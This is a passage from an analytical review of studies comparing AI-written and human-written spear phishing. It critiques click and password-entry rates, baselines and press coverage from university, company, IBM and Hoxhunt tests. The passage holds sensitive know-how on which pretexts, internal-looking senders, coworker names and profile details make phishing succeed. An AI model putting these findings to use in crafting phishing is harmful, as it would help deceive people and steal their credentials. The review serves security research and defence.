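The ratio for compromise could also be different. Baillon and colleagues sent ministry staff a fake message from the IT department about mailbox storage. In the control group, 68 per cent of those who clicked then entered a password. A password request fits a message about an account, but it would look odd after a conference invitation. The personalised emails in Braunschweig may therefore have been better at getting clicks than they would have been at getting passwords.

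### The human expert's lead

The human expert got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, a rate of 24 per cent, with an interval of about 17 to 34 per cent. The AI's rate was 10.4 per cent, which is 14 percentage points lower, with an interval of 5 to 22 points for the difference. In the earlier Harvard study by Heiding and colleagues, which used a much stronger commercial model, the AI and the human experts did equally well.

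The Braunschweig comparison is better designed than the Harvard one in one respect. The Harvard experts sent one email to their whole group, while the Braunschweig expert wrote 100 separate emails, using the same sources and invented senders as the AI. The lead is therefore hard to attribute to a lucky choice of topic.

But one person wrote all 100 emails. The interval of 17 to 34 per cent allows for chance in who received the emails and whether they clicked, but not for differences between writers. Another phishing expert might have scored 12 or 40 per cent. The result shows that this researcher beat this AI system, but comparing the system with human experts in general would require several writers.

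The expert's rate also doesn't set a limit on what AI could achieve, although Czybik and colleagues call it "an upper bound on the potential performance of more advanced models". The expert had only seven minutes per person, about a fifth of the time the Harvard team needed for research and writing by hand. More time might have produced better emails, and a model could eventually do better than a hurried human.

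It is also unclear whether the expert won by writing better emails or by reading the web pages more accurately. In the AI system, one model picked out the relevant parts of each page and another combined them into a profile. The model that wrote the email was given the profile but not the pages. Any mistake or omission in the first two steps carried over into the email, while the expert could read the pages directly and ignore anything that seemed to be about somebody else.

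Czybik and colleagues say the AI's emails were limited mainly by the quality of the profiles. If they are right, much of the expert's lead came from the research stage. Giving the same AI the expert's notes would have tested this. A survey of people who had clicked might also have helped, but only 19 of 498 completed it, and very few of those 19 had received the expert's emails.

### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

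One might expect an attacker who knows more about someone to write them a more convincing email. In Braunschweig, the people about whom the AI had compiled the most were the least likely to click on its emails. The generic emails show little such pattern:

| Length of profile | AI spear phishing | Generic phishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 points |
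| Medium (477 to 656) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 points |
| Long (over 656) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 points |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the long profiles were roughly 500 words or more. Among staff with these profiles, the AI's advantage over generic phishing was 0.9 points, with an interval of about −2.7 to 4.5, so personalisation may not have helped the attacker with this third of the staff. Nearly all the benefit came from the other two thirds, where the AI's emails did about twice as well as the generic ones.

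Czybik and colleagues think the AI used long profiles poorly. In their view, a model given a few facts about someone repeats them directly, but a model given many facts rephrases and generalises them until the email no longer feels personal. They support this with three measures of how much text carried over from one stage to the next.

1. **From web pages to profile.** The team compared how often each word appeared in the extracted web text and in the profile, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. At the 60th percentile, the score was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones.
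2. **From profile to email.** The team calculated what share of the profile's words also appeared in the email. The median was 18 per cent for short and medium profiles and 17 per cent for long ones.
3. **Shared topics.** The team took the 15 most frequent words in the profile and in the email, leaving out common words such as "the", and divided the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together. The score was 0.1 or less for 65 per cent of emails based on short profiles, 62 per cent for medium and 70 per cent for long. With two full lists, a score that low means they had at most two words in common.

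These measures don't establish the explanation. The first measure falls steadily as profiles get longer, but the click rate doesn't. Medium profiles scored much closer to long ones than to short ones, yet people with medium profiles clicked almost as often as people with short ones. If emails worked because they closely copied the source text, those based on medium profiles should have drawn noticeably fewer clicks than those based on short ones.

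The second measure is a share of the profile, so it tends to fall when the profile is longer, even if the email contains just as many personal details. The emails based on long profiles probably reused more words. Seventeen per cent of a profile with more than 656 tokens is at least 111 tokens, while 18 per cent of one with at most 476 is no more than 86. The differences in the third measure are small, which is surprising given that the click rate halved. The team also collected clicks anonymously, without linking them to individuals, so it did not test whether emails with more overlap drew more clicks.

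People with long profiles seem to have been less responsive to the AI's emails in particular, rather than more careful in general. Their click rate for AI spear phishing was 6.0 points lower than that of people with short and medium profiles combined, but their rate for generic phishing was only 0.6 points lower. The difference between these two gaps is 5.5 points, with an interval of about 0.9 to 10. This evidence is fragile, because only 10 people with long profiles clicked on generic phishing, and the result could be due to chance when the rates are compared as ratios instead of differences.

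The emails' topics may explain this, though the team did not test it. At a university, the people with the most written about them online are likely to be senior academics, who get plenty of unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations. They may have ignored the AI's emails as ordinary academic spam, without suspecting phishing. A technician or an administrator with a short profile gets fewer such invitations and might be more curious about one. This would also explain why these academics were about as likely as other staff to click on a survey or a password request.

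Errors could have contributed too. The team sorted people by the length of the AI's profile, not by how much accurate information was available about them, and it acknowledges that some profiles mixed up people with similar names. Longer profiles have more room for such mistakes, and the system had no reliable way to separate correct details from wrong ones. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, where participants supplied the facts about their own work, the share who said they would click rose from 31.9 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 43.0 per cent at the highest. But a third of participants' comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or didn't fit their job.

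*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, also found that more tailoring can work less well. In a simulated campaign at a professional services organisation, emails that AI tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the action on the linked page than emails it tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail can make people suspicious.

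### Are the click rates a lower bound?

Czybik and colleagues argue that real attackers would do better than their AI did, because the researchers used small models and the staff had been trained and warned in advance. Each reason gives some support for expecting a click rate above the 10 per cent observed, but less for expecting a higher ratio of clicks on personalised emails to clicks on generic ones.

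The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They were far smaller than the leading commercial models of the time, and models have improved a great deal since. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, but the team did not measure whether better profiles led to more clicks. The Utrecht thesis found no significant difference between emails by GPT-4o and by its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, so a better model does not automatically bring more clicks. A stronger model would probably have helped more in Braunschweig, where the weakness was in finding and sorting the facts, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

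Staff received the warning a week before the first phishing emails. It said that a phishing exercise was coming, though not exactly when, and instructed them to delete anything suspicious. This probably lowered the click rate. As support, the team cites Baillon and colleagues, who found that sending a ministry's staff three emails about the dangers of phishing reduced their click rate by about 7 percentage points, from roughly a third. However, those staff did not know that a test was coming, so the study can't show how much a warning of an imminent test matters.

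Training is the weakest of the three reasons. Ho and colleagues randomised employees to receive different kinds of training or none when they clicked on a simulated phishing email. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. If training had a similar effect in Braunschweig, untrained staff would not have clicked much more often.

Warnings and training could have made the ratio larger even if they lowered every click rate, because people on their guard may learn to spot a crude password email but still fall for a plausible invitation. In Ho and colleagues' results, the click rate for an email about a compromised login was 3.4 per cent among untrained staff and about 1 per cent among trained staff, while the rate for an email about holiday policy was near 31 per cent in both groups. The holiday email's click rate was therefore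 9 times the login email's among untrained staff and nearly 30 times among trained staff. The pattern isn't universal, since training made little difference to another password email. Still, the AI's advantage over generic phishing could be smaller among people who have had no warning.

The team had the university's spam filter let its emails through, which a criminal could not arrange. This raises the click rate by an amount that depends on the filter. In a separate test in Braunschweig, the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, so the arrangement may have made little difference there. In California, Ho and colleagues had a similar arrangement, but a configuration error disabled it for one group in each of two months. Microsoft's filter then quarantined nearly all of the simulated phishing emails sent to those groups. An attacker using the Braunschweig system could therefore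 get clicks from about 10 per cent of targets at one organisation and almost none at another.

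## Simulated campaigns at other universities and companies

The Harvard and Braunschweig systems wrote a separate email for each person. In most tests at other organisations, AI wrote one email for a whole workforce, so these tests measure its writing more than its ability to research individuals. In the best-controlled of them, at a US university, AI did about as well as a professional writer. Elsewhere the outcome depended heavily on the emails' topics. The one series in which AI overtook human experts comes from a company that sells phishing training. Most of the tests used versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's models.

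### Emails posing as internal mail at a US university

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated campaign that reached 9,129 employees of a large public university. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from inside an organisation, usually through a hijacked account. To simulate this, the university's security team let the emails bypass its filters and made them appear to come from internal addresses.

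The campaign used three scenarios, based on attacks the university had seen before:

- **Supervisor.** The recipient's own supervisor asks for some information about professional development.
- **Timely.** An official university address invites the recipient to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse.
- **Common.** An employee the recipient doesn't know offers them remote work.

For each scenario, GPT-4 and a person with a professional background in communications each wrote one email from the same short instructions. That made six emails in all, with only two in each comparison. The link led to a page that asked for data such as login details, so the experiment measured compromise as well as clicks. The percentages below are shares of the emails sent.

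| Scenario | Author | Sent | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | AI | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Timely | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Timely | AI | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Common | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Common | AI | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All three | Human | 4,652 | 50.7% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
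| All three | AI | 4,477 | 49.8% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

The team used t-tests to compare the authors. A t-value is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and in samples this large, a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also corrected for the number of comparisons, since when many are made, some will look significant by chance.

The AI-written eclipse email got significantly more opens (t = 2.4), clicks (t = 3.7) and data entries (t = 2.6) than the human-written one. The human-written job offer got significantly more opens than the AI-written one (t = 4.0), but not significantly more clicks or data entries. The supervisor emails did not differ significantly on any measure.

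Bethany and colleagues also mark AI's overall lead in clicks as statistically significant, which looks like a mistake. The t-value of 1.84 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before any correction. The lead is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.1 to 2.5.

That lead comes entirely from the eclipse email. In the other two scenarios combined, 391 of 2,998 people clicked on the AI's emails (13.0 per cent) and 402 of 3,061 clicked on the human's (13.1 per cent). The AI's email about eclipse glasses got about 1.6 times as many clicks per email sent as the human's, partly because more people opened it. Of those who opened it, 26 per cent clicked, compared with 18 per cent for the human's.

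The t-test shows that one eclipse email beat another, but with only one email from each author, it can't show that GPT-4 would usually write the better one. The same limit applies to the two ties, although they were measured much more precisely than the tie at Harvard. For the supervisor emails, the interval for the difference in click rates is about 3 points either way, compared with 28 at Harvard. The Braunschweig team's two generic emails, one by a human and one by AI, also had similar click rates.

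The scenario made far more difference than who wrote the email. People were 4.6 times as likely to click on a supervisor email as on a job offer and about 10 times as likely to enter data. The instructions fixed the scenario for both writers and required urgency, so the comparison did not test a skilled attacker's judgement about which story to tell.

The researchers also made small edits to the human's emails so that they matched the AI's in sender, subject matter, personalisation and urgency. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording, but it may have removed some of the advantage of a good human writer, who might have chosen a better subject or judged the urgency better.

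Bethany and colleagues describe their writer as representing "the upper-end of human ability" in persuasive writing. But persuasive writing is a different skill from deception, and the human experts at Harvard and Braunschweig specialised in phishing. Bethany and colleagues also write in their summary that AI matched "communications professionals", though they tested only one.

The data on compromise are valuable because the Harvard and Braunschweig experiments did not measure what people did after clicking. About 44 per cent of the people who clicked then entered data, whether AI or the human had written the email. The share varied much more by scenario: 50 per cent for the supervisor emails, 39 per cent for the eclipse and 23 per cent for the job offer. A click on a supervisor email was therefore more than twice as likely to give an attacker data as a click on the job offer.

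The university sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. They rated how much various features had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The internal address averaged 4.77, the email's relevance 4.35 and its urgency 3.43. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day, a coincidence that helped the attacker. With so few replies the averages are rough, but they suggest that the address was a major reason people entered their data. A criminal without access to an internal account should expect lower rates than these, whether a person or a language model writes the email.

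### Three companies, two different topics

Bethany and colleagues used the same pretext for the human-written and AI-written emails. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) compared emails with different pretexts at three companies based mainly in Central Europe. The AI-written email got ten times as many clicks as the comparison email at one company and about half as many at another.

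The companies were a hospitality firm with fewer than 250 employees, a financial firm with about 1,500 and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. The researchers gave a free version of ChatGPT public material about each company, such as its LinkedIn posts and press releases. ChatGPT then wrote an invitation to a staff survey on a subject the company had been promoting. Everyone at a company who was sent the survey email got the same version, so it was tailored only to the employer.

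The researchers wrote the comparison email themselves. It told staff that their account was blocked and that they had to set up a second login check to reactivate it. At the manufacturer, the researchers modelled it on an email from the company's previous campaign. Both test emails led to an imitation Microsoft login page.

| Company | Email | Sent | Clicked | Entered a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
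| Hospitality | Blocked account | 21 | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
| Hospitality | AI survey | 18 | 8 (44%) | 3 (17%) |
| Finance | Blocked account | 567 | 12 (2.1%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Finance | AI survey | 589 | 125 (21.2%) | 59 (10.0%) |
| Manufacturing | Blocked account | 17,751 | 936 (5.3%) | 531 (3.0%) |
| Manufacturing | AI survey | 17,753 | 499 (2.8%) | 243 (1.4%) |

These rates are lower than the ones Weinz and colleagues emphasise, which include only people who opened the email. By that measure, the click rate for the AI survey at the financial firm was 31.5 per cent.

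Chance can't explain the results at the two larger companies. AI led by 19 percentage points at the financial firm (interval about 16 to 23) and trailed by 2.5 points at the manufacturer (interval 2.1 to 2.9). Combining the three companies' results would be misleading. AI trails by 3.4 per cent to 5.2 per cent in the combined figures, but only because 97 per cent of the AI emails went to the manufacturer's staff.

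The most likely explanation is that each email suited one workforce better than the other. Weinz and colleagues suggest that the financial firm's staff already used a second login check, so a request to set one up meant little to them. The manufacturer's employees were spread around the world and may have had less interest in a corporate survey. Some may have believed the survey was real but not bothered to fill it in, in which case the attack failed even though it deceived them.

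Weinz and colleagues rightly chose not to test the AI email statistically against the others, because the emails differ in too many ways. If the researchers had written a survey invitation from the same public material, the comparison would have shown something about AI's writing. But the experiment can't show whether AI gave the attacker any uplift.

It does show what an attacker could get with a free tool and an employer's public posts. At the financial firm, one person in ten gave away a password, although the company trained its staff and ran at least two simulated campaigns every year. At the manufacturer, the AI's email did worse than the other one but still collected 243 passwords.

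One doubt about the Braunschweig experiment was whether people who clicked on a friendly invitation would be as likely to enter a password as people who clicked on an account warning. At the manufacturer, they were slightly less likely to do so. Of those who clicked on the survey invitation, 49 per cent entered a password, compared with 57 per cent for the blocked-account warning.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, the Utrecht thesis, tested emails that AI had tailored to staff using demographic and job data. These emails got significantly more clicks and completed actions than generic ones. The baseline has a different weakness here, because the figures for generic emails came from a historical benchmark, so staff had received the two kinds of email at different times.

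Click rates can differ considerably between campaigns even when the emails are nearly the same, as with the password emails at Braunschweig. Such a difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, or hide one. The thesis's comparisons between kinds of AI email are more trustworthy because those emails were all part of the same experiment.

### IBM's contest

Security companies have also compared AI with the people they employ to test clients' defences. In 2023, IBM sent staff at a global healthcare company one phishing email written by ChatGPT and one written by its own specialists. The click rate was 14 per cent for the human email and 11 per cent for the AI email.

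TechRepublic reported this as a "3% better click rate" for the humans. The difference is 3 percentage points, and the human email got about 27 per cent more clicks. This difference may be due to chance. IBM says each email went to more than 800 employees. If 800 people received each email, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 6 percentage points. If the 800 people were split between the two emails, it runs from about −2 to 8.

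IBM's specialists and ChatGPT also worked from different information. The specialists researched the company, found it had recently launched a wellness programme for employees, and wrote a survey invitation about it in the name of someone with authority over the subject. ChatGPT had only the recipients' industry, healthcare, to work from. It identified career advancement as a common concern in the industry and wrote about that in the name of a human resources manager.

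IBM attributes the human email's win partly to emotional intelligence, but also to its reference to something real at the company and its shorter subject line. ChatGPT had not been told about the company's wellness programme, so it could not have mentioned it. A test by Weinz and colleagues, who partly followed IBM's method, suggests what might have happened if ChatGPT had been given such information. They gave it public facts about each employer, and it wrote survey invitations much like the one by IBM's specialists. The click rates were 21 per cent at one company and 3 per cent at another.

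The choice of company may also have affected the result. Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many employees to click. The remaining one may have had more reason to trust its staff not to click. That would probably lower both click rates without obviously favouring either set of emails.

The human-written email's lead, if real, took much more time to achieve. IBM's team usually needs about 16 hours to prepare a phishing email, while ChatGPT produced its email in five minutes. The five minutes exclude the time IBM's team spent developing the instructions, though an attacker could reuse those.

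### Hoxhunt's series from 2023 to 2025

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has compared AI with its own human testers three times. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives the click rates below. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
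| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human red team | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

The click rate for AI emails was 31 per cent lower than for the human testers' emails in 2023 and 24 per cent higher in March 2025, the last round in the report. The 2025 difference was about five clicks per thousand emails.

The AI side of the contest changed substantially between the first two rounds. In 2023, ChatGPT and the human testers each wrote an attack from the same single prompt. Techzine reported that the 2023 study covered more than 53,000 email users in over 100 countries. By November 2024, Hoxhunt had replaced the single prompt with an AI agent that received details about each recipient, such as their role and country. The agent's job was to invent new attacks and to make human-written attacks more effective. Hoxhunt kept refining the agent's model and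 instructions, and the agent sent 70,000 emails in each of the last two rounds.

#### Why the improvement is not 55 per cent

Hoxhunt's headline figure is a 55 per cent improvement in AI's performance relative to humans between 2023 and 2025. The company got this by adding AI's 31 per cent deficit in 2023 to its 24 per cent lead in 2025.

The sum gives the change in percentage points, since AI's click rate rose by 55 points, from 69 per cent of the human rate to 124 per cent of it. Relative to its starting value, this ratio grew by about 80 per cent (1.24 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.8), so the headline figure understates the percentage improvement.

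More importantly, both the 55 and 80 per cent figures reflect a fall in the human testers' click rate, not an improvement in AI's. The human testers' rate fell by almost half between 2023 and March 2025, from 4.2 to 2.25 per cent, while AI's fell slightly. If the human testers' rate had stayed at 4.2 per cent, AI would still have been about a third behind in 2025.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes this drop and takes it to mean that people became almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing. That is possible, since Hoxhunt had trained all the recipients, but the human testers' emails and the mix of recipients could also have changed.

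Hoxhunt argues that the ratio between the click rates is more informative than the rates themselves, and warns against comparing the 2023 rates with later ones because the method changed. A ratio cancels out anything that affects both kinds of email equally, such as recipients becoming more careful, but not a change in the task. In 2023, both sides worked from the same prompt, but the later agent had information about its targets and some human attacks to build on. Hoxhunt's warning therefore applies to the 55 per cent figure as well.

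#### The last two rounds

The rounds of November 2024 and March 2025 make a better comparison, because Hoxhunt used the agent in both. The agent's click rate rose by about a third, from 2.1 to 2.78 per cent, while the human testers' rate barely changed. In November, the agent was better than the human testers at fooling novices but worse at fooling people with more than six months of training. By March, it was at least as good as the testers at every level of experience.

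With 70,000 emails in each round, chance is unlikely to explain either the rise in AI's click rate or its lead in March. Hoxhunt doesn't give the number of human-written emails, but even if there were only 7,000, the interval for the lead would be about 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Unless the recipients changed, the agent probably improved over those few months. Hoxhunt refined both the model and the instructions, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

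It is less clear that AI beat human experts, because some of the agent's emails were improved versions of human ones. Hoxhunt doesn't report separate click rates for the attacks the agent invented and those it reworked. If the reworked attacks did best, the result would be better evidence that AI helps skilled attackers than that it outperforms them. That would still be useful, since the 2023 Harvard experiment left open whether AI helps or hinders such attackers.

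The human emails may also have been less tailored than the agent's. Hoxhunt describes the agent as replacing "traditional attack libraries", which suggests that at least some of the human emails were ready-made. An email tailored to the recipient's role and country might beat a ready-made one, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Hoxhunt controlled the emails, chose the recipients and counted the clicks, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. In the same report that says AI won, the company advertises the agent as part of its training and recommends that kind of training over its competitors'. But it also published the two earlier rounds, in which its human testers won. Osterman Research suggests repeating the test on people trained by other methods, which would show whether AI's lead extends beyond Hoxhunt's customers.

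Even so, a single lucky email is very unlikely to account for AI's lead in Hoxhunt's March 2025 test. Hoxhunt's agent created attacks to suit different recipients, and its click rate is an average over 70,000 emails to users on a platform that serves many employers. IBM's result rests on two emails and the university's on six, so one well-chosen subject could have decided either result.

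## Studies that ask people to judge messages written for them

Simulated campaigns work only if the recipients don't know about them, which restricts what researchers can send. An email that names a real colleague and project could cause trouble between coworkers. Researchers also learn little about why an email worked if few recipients answer questions afterwards, as happened at Braunschweig.

Some researchers therefore show people the messages openly. Participants consent, supply facts about themselves, and say how they would respond to messages that use those facts. Each participant can judge several messages, so researchers can compare how the same person responds to human-written and AI-written ones. Participants can also explain each choice. The drawback is that these studies measure stated responses rather than actual clicks.

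### Twelve text messages per person

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with student writers at Brigham Young University. The journal version, published in August 2026, has more cautious conclusions.

Forty-one people told the team about their job, their hobbies and something they had recently posted on social media. About a month later, 25 of them came in for an interview and received 12 text messages written for them, each printed on paper inside a picture of a phone. GPT-4 had written six of the messages and students the other six, and each set had two messages on each topic. Participants ranked the messages from most to least likely to get a click, then marked the point above which they would have opened the link. The team did not explicitly tell them that the messages were phishing.

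The human baseline was modest. The 99 students had practised writing phishing messages in class, but they were novices and had 15 minutes to write up to four messages each. They worked from the same short instructions as GPT-4. The team discarded incomplete and obviously poor student messages before choosing at random from the rest.

Participants placed 28.0 per cent of GPT-4's messages above their click mark (42 of 150) and 21.3 per cent of the students' (32 of 150). The difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's. The two sets of messages had almost the same average rank. In the journal version, Francia and colleagues conclude that the study shows neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equal. They estimate that a study would need about 100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of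 detecting a difference of 6.7 points, and about 165 for a difference of 5 points.

The links may account for some of GPT-4's lead. Seventy-one per cent of the students typed a placeholder instead of a web address, which the researchers replaced with a shortened TinyURL link. Only one of GPT-4's messages needed this. Ten of the 25 participants said shortened links made them wary, although GPT-4 also invented some shortened links. Emojis probably worked against GPT-4. They appeared in 66 per cent of its messages and 2 per cent of the students', and all six participants who discussed how emojis affected credibility said they made a message less believable. A real attacker could easily replace the shortened links and remove the emojis.

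The topic of a message affected whether participants would click more than its author did. They would have clicked on 38 per cent of the messages about their job, compared with 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent of those about social media posts. The higher rate for job messages is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. One participant, who worked at a credit union, said a fraud alert looked just like the ones staff received at work.

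Participants also guessed which messages AI had written, and they were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They would have been right about 82 per cent of the time if they had attributed every message with an emoji to AI and every other message to a human. Five participants mentioned emojis when explaining their guesses; two took them as a sign of AI and three as a sign of a human.

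### "80% of cases"

Participants in the BYU research said they would have clicked on 28 per cent of the AI's printed messages, and the AI's lead over the students may be due to chance. In September 2026, the local news outlets KSL and the Daily Herald reported the figure as how often AI's messages had "fooled" people. KSL's headline was *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, and the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that AI "often exceeded" humans in deceptiveness.

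KSL also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80 per cent of cases. This figure likely comes from the 2024 preprint. Francia and colleagues estimated an 80 per cent probability that GPT-4's messages had the higher odds of an intended click, which is the probability that GPT-4 was ahead overall, not the share of cases in which it did better. The same calculation gave only a 20 per cent probability that GPT-4's odds were more than 50 per cent higher.

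GPT-4's advantage looks smaller when counted by participant. GPT-4 did better with 12 people, the students did better with 7, and the two tied with 6. So GPT-4 matched or beat the students with 18 of the 25 people (72 per cent), while the students matched or beat GPT-4 with 13 (52 per cent). Reporters aren't solely to blame for the misreading, since the Daily Herald attributes the 80 per cent statement to Jerson Francia, the study's lead author.

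The headline's present tense is also misleading, because the study compared messages that students wrote in early 2023 with messages that GPT-4 generated from a very simple prompt. Today's models are far more capable, but this study provides no evidence of how well they would do.

### What each layer of work detail added

KSL's article also reports that messages that mention a coworker are "2.3 times more likely to be clicked on" than messages from a generic organisation. The figure seems to come from *Engineered Persuasion*, a September 2026 preprint by Francia and colleagues.

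Researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States through an online platform. Participants typed in facts about their work, and GPT-4o immediately wrote them eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

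| Details GPT-4o received | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails drew clearly more intended clicks than the least detailed ones. The study included no human-written emails, so its results concern the value of personal details and can't show whether AI uses them better than a human would.

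The figure of 2.3 matches an odds ratio of 2.29 between the highest and lowest levels. Odds are the number of people who would click divided by the number who would not, and a ratio of odds is usually larger than a ratio of percentages. The percentages here are 43.0 and 31.9, a ratio of about 1.3. The odds ratio calculated directly from them is 1.6. The researchers' model gives 2.29 because it allows for some people being more likely to click than others. For the comparison that KSL describes, the figures are 47.3 per cent for emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker and 31.0 per cent for emails from a department or organisation, a ratio of 1.5.

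The coworker's name may nevertheless have been the most valuable detail. The published percentages imply that, at the highest level, participants would have clicked on 142 of the 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker (47 per cent), but only 12 of the other 58 (21 per cent), a lower rate than for emails that used only the employer's name. However, GPT-4o chose the sender, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Francia and colleagues would have had to assign the sender and the coworker's name at random to separate their effects.

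Some problems concerned the channel or the requested action more than the amount of detail. Of 62 comments about using email as the channel, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams, and another would have expected a phone call. Comments about the requested action were also mostly negative, especially when an email asked for passwords or sensitive documents. An outsider who can find someone's job title online is less likely to know how that person's office shares files.

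Personal detail also changed what people would do if they didn't click. Among responses other than clicking, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, while the share choosing to delete it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. If people behave the same way at work, security teams will hear about fewer of the personalised emails that fail and have less chance to warn others.

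These conditions probably favoured the attacker, because participants supplied the facts themselves. Even so, GPT-4o added some false details, such as an events team that one participant's workplace didn't have.

### Emails judged by strangers

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, tested emails based on social media posts instead of work details. They collected 3,268 public posts from 200 Instagram profiles and had five language models write nearly 18,000 emails to the profiles' owners, but sent none of them. To study human reactions, they chose 35 of these emails and 35 real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

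Seventy people recruited online each read three phishing emails, either all AI-written or all real, and two harmless ones. They rated how suspicious each email seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw the AI-written phishing found it slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails, with average ratings of 2.75 and 3.11. Those who saw the real phishing gave it an average of 4.44 and the harmless emails 2.83.

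That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A work email can easily seem odd to someone who doesn't know the sender, the recipient or the business they are discussing, whereas the AI's emails made sense on their own.

The gap between the AI's emails and the real phishing is large, but the baseline was weak. The researchers used language models to sort 6,000 emails from the database, and the models classified 3,937 as spear phishing. They rated only 8.6 per cent of those as personalised and only 51 per cent as written in natural language. A database of reported phishing also leaves out emails that nobody recognised as phishing, which probably include some of the best.

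Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the social media material, because the largest gaps in the models' scores were in personalisation and the credibility of the sender. But the gap in natural language was also close to 50 percentage points, and was among the largest in the human participants' ratings, so fluent writing alone might explain much of the difference in suspicion. The researchers could have tested this by including fluent AI-written emails with no personal details, or by asking people to write emails from the same posts.

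The participants were also judging emails written to other people, so they couldn't tell whether the personal details were true. A typical email contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like. Only one or two of these came from the target's posts, and the models had invented most of the rest. An invented friend or club makes an email look personal to a stranger, but the target would know that the friend or club doesn't exist. In both Brigham Young studies, participants rejected messages for this kind of mistake, including one that mentioned a colleague called Mike when the recipient had no colleague by that name.

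### Why a stated intention is not a click rate

Across all four levels in *Engineered Persuasion*, participants said they would open the link in 37 per cent of cases. In live tests of AI-written spear phishing, Czybik and colleagues recorded a click rate of 10 per cent, and Heiding and colleagues recorded 54 per cent. The 37 per cent figure is based on what participants said they would do, so it isn't an estimate of either click rate.

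Asking people openly can bias their answers in both directions. Participants who know that an email is simulated phishing have reason to be careful, and some may want to appear careful. But they also read every message, while real recipients miss or ignore many. The survey for *Engineered Persuasion* had no option to ignore an email, so people who would have scrolled past it had to choose another answer. We don't know which bias is larger.

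Ranking messages may also inflate the number that people say they would click. Participants in the text-message study placed about three of their 12 messages above the click mark. After sorting messages from best to worst, people may feel that the top few deserve a click, even if none would have fooled them if it had arrived alone during a normal day.

The printed texts also had no sender's number, and 17 of the 25 participants cited something about the sender as a reason for suspicion. Several wanted to know how a stranger had got their phone number. A trusted address seemed to matter a great deal in the live test by Bethany and colleagues, but studies that show only the text of a message can't measure the effect of the address.

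A comparison between two messages is more trustworthy than either message's rate alone, because much the same biases affect both. But people asked to evaluate a message probably pay more attention to its wording and details than they would while clearing an inbox, so small differences in writing may matter more in these studies than in real attacks. The finding that topic matters has better support, because the choice of scenario also made a large difference to real clicks in simulated campaigns.

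Francia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their click mark predicts live clicks, and they propose comparing the method directly with authorised field tests. One way would be to show half of a group a set of messages openly and send the same messages unannounced to the other half.

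## False identities kept up in long chats and phone calls

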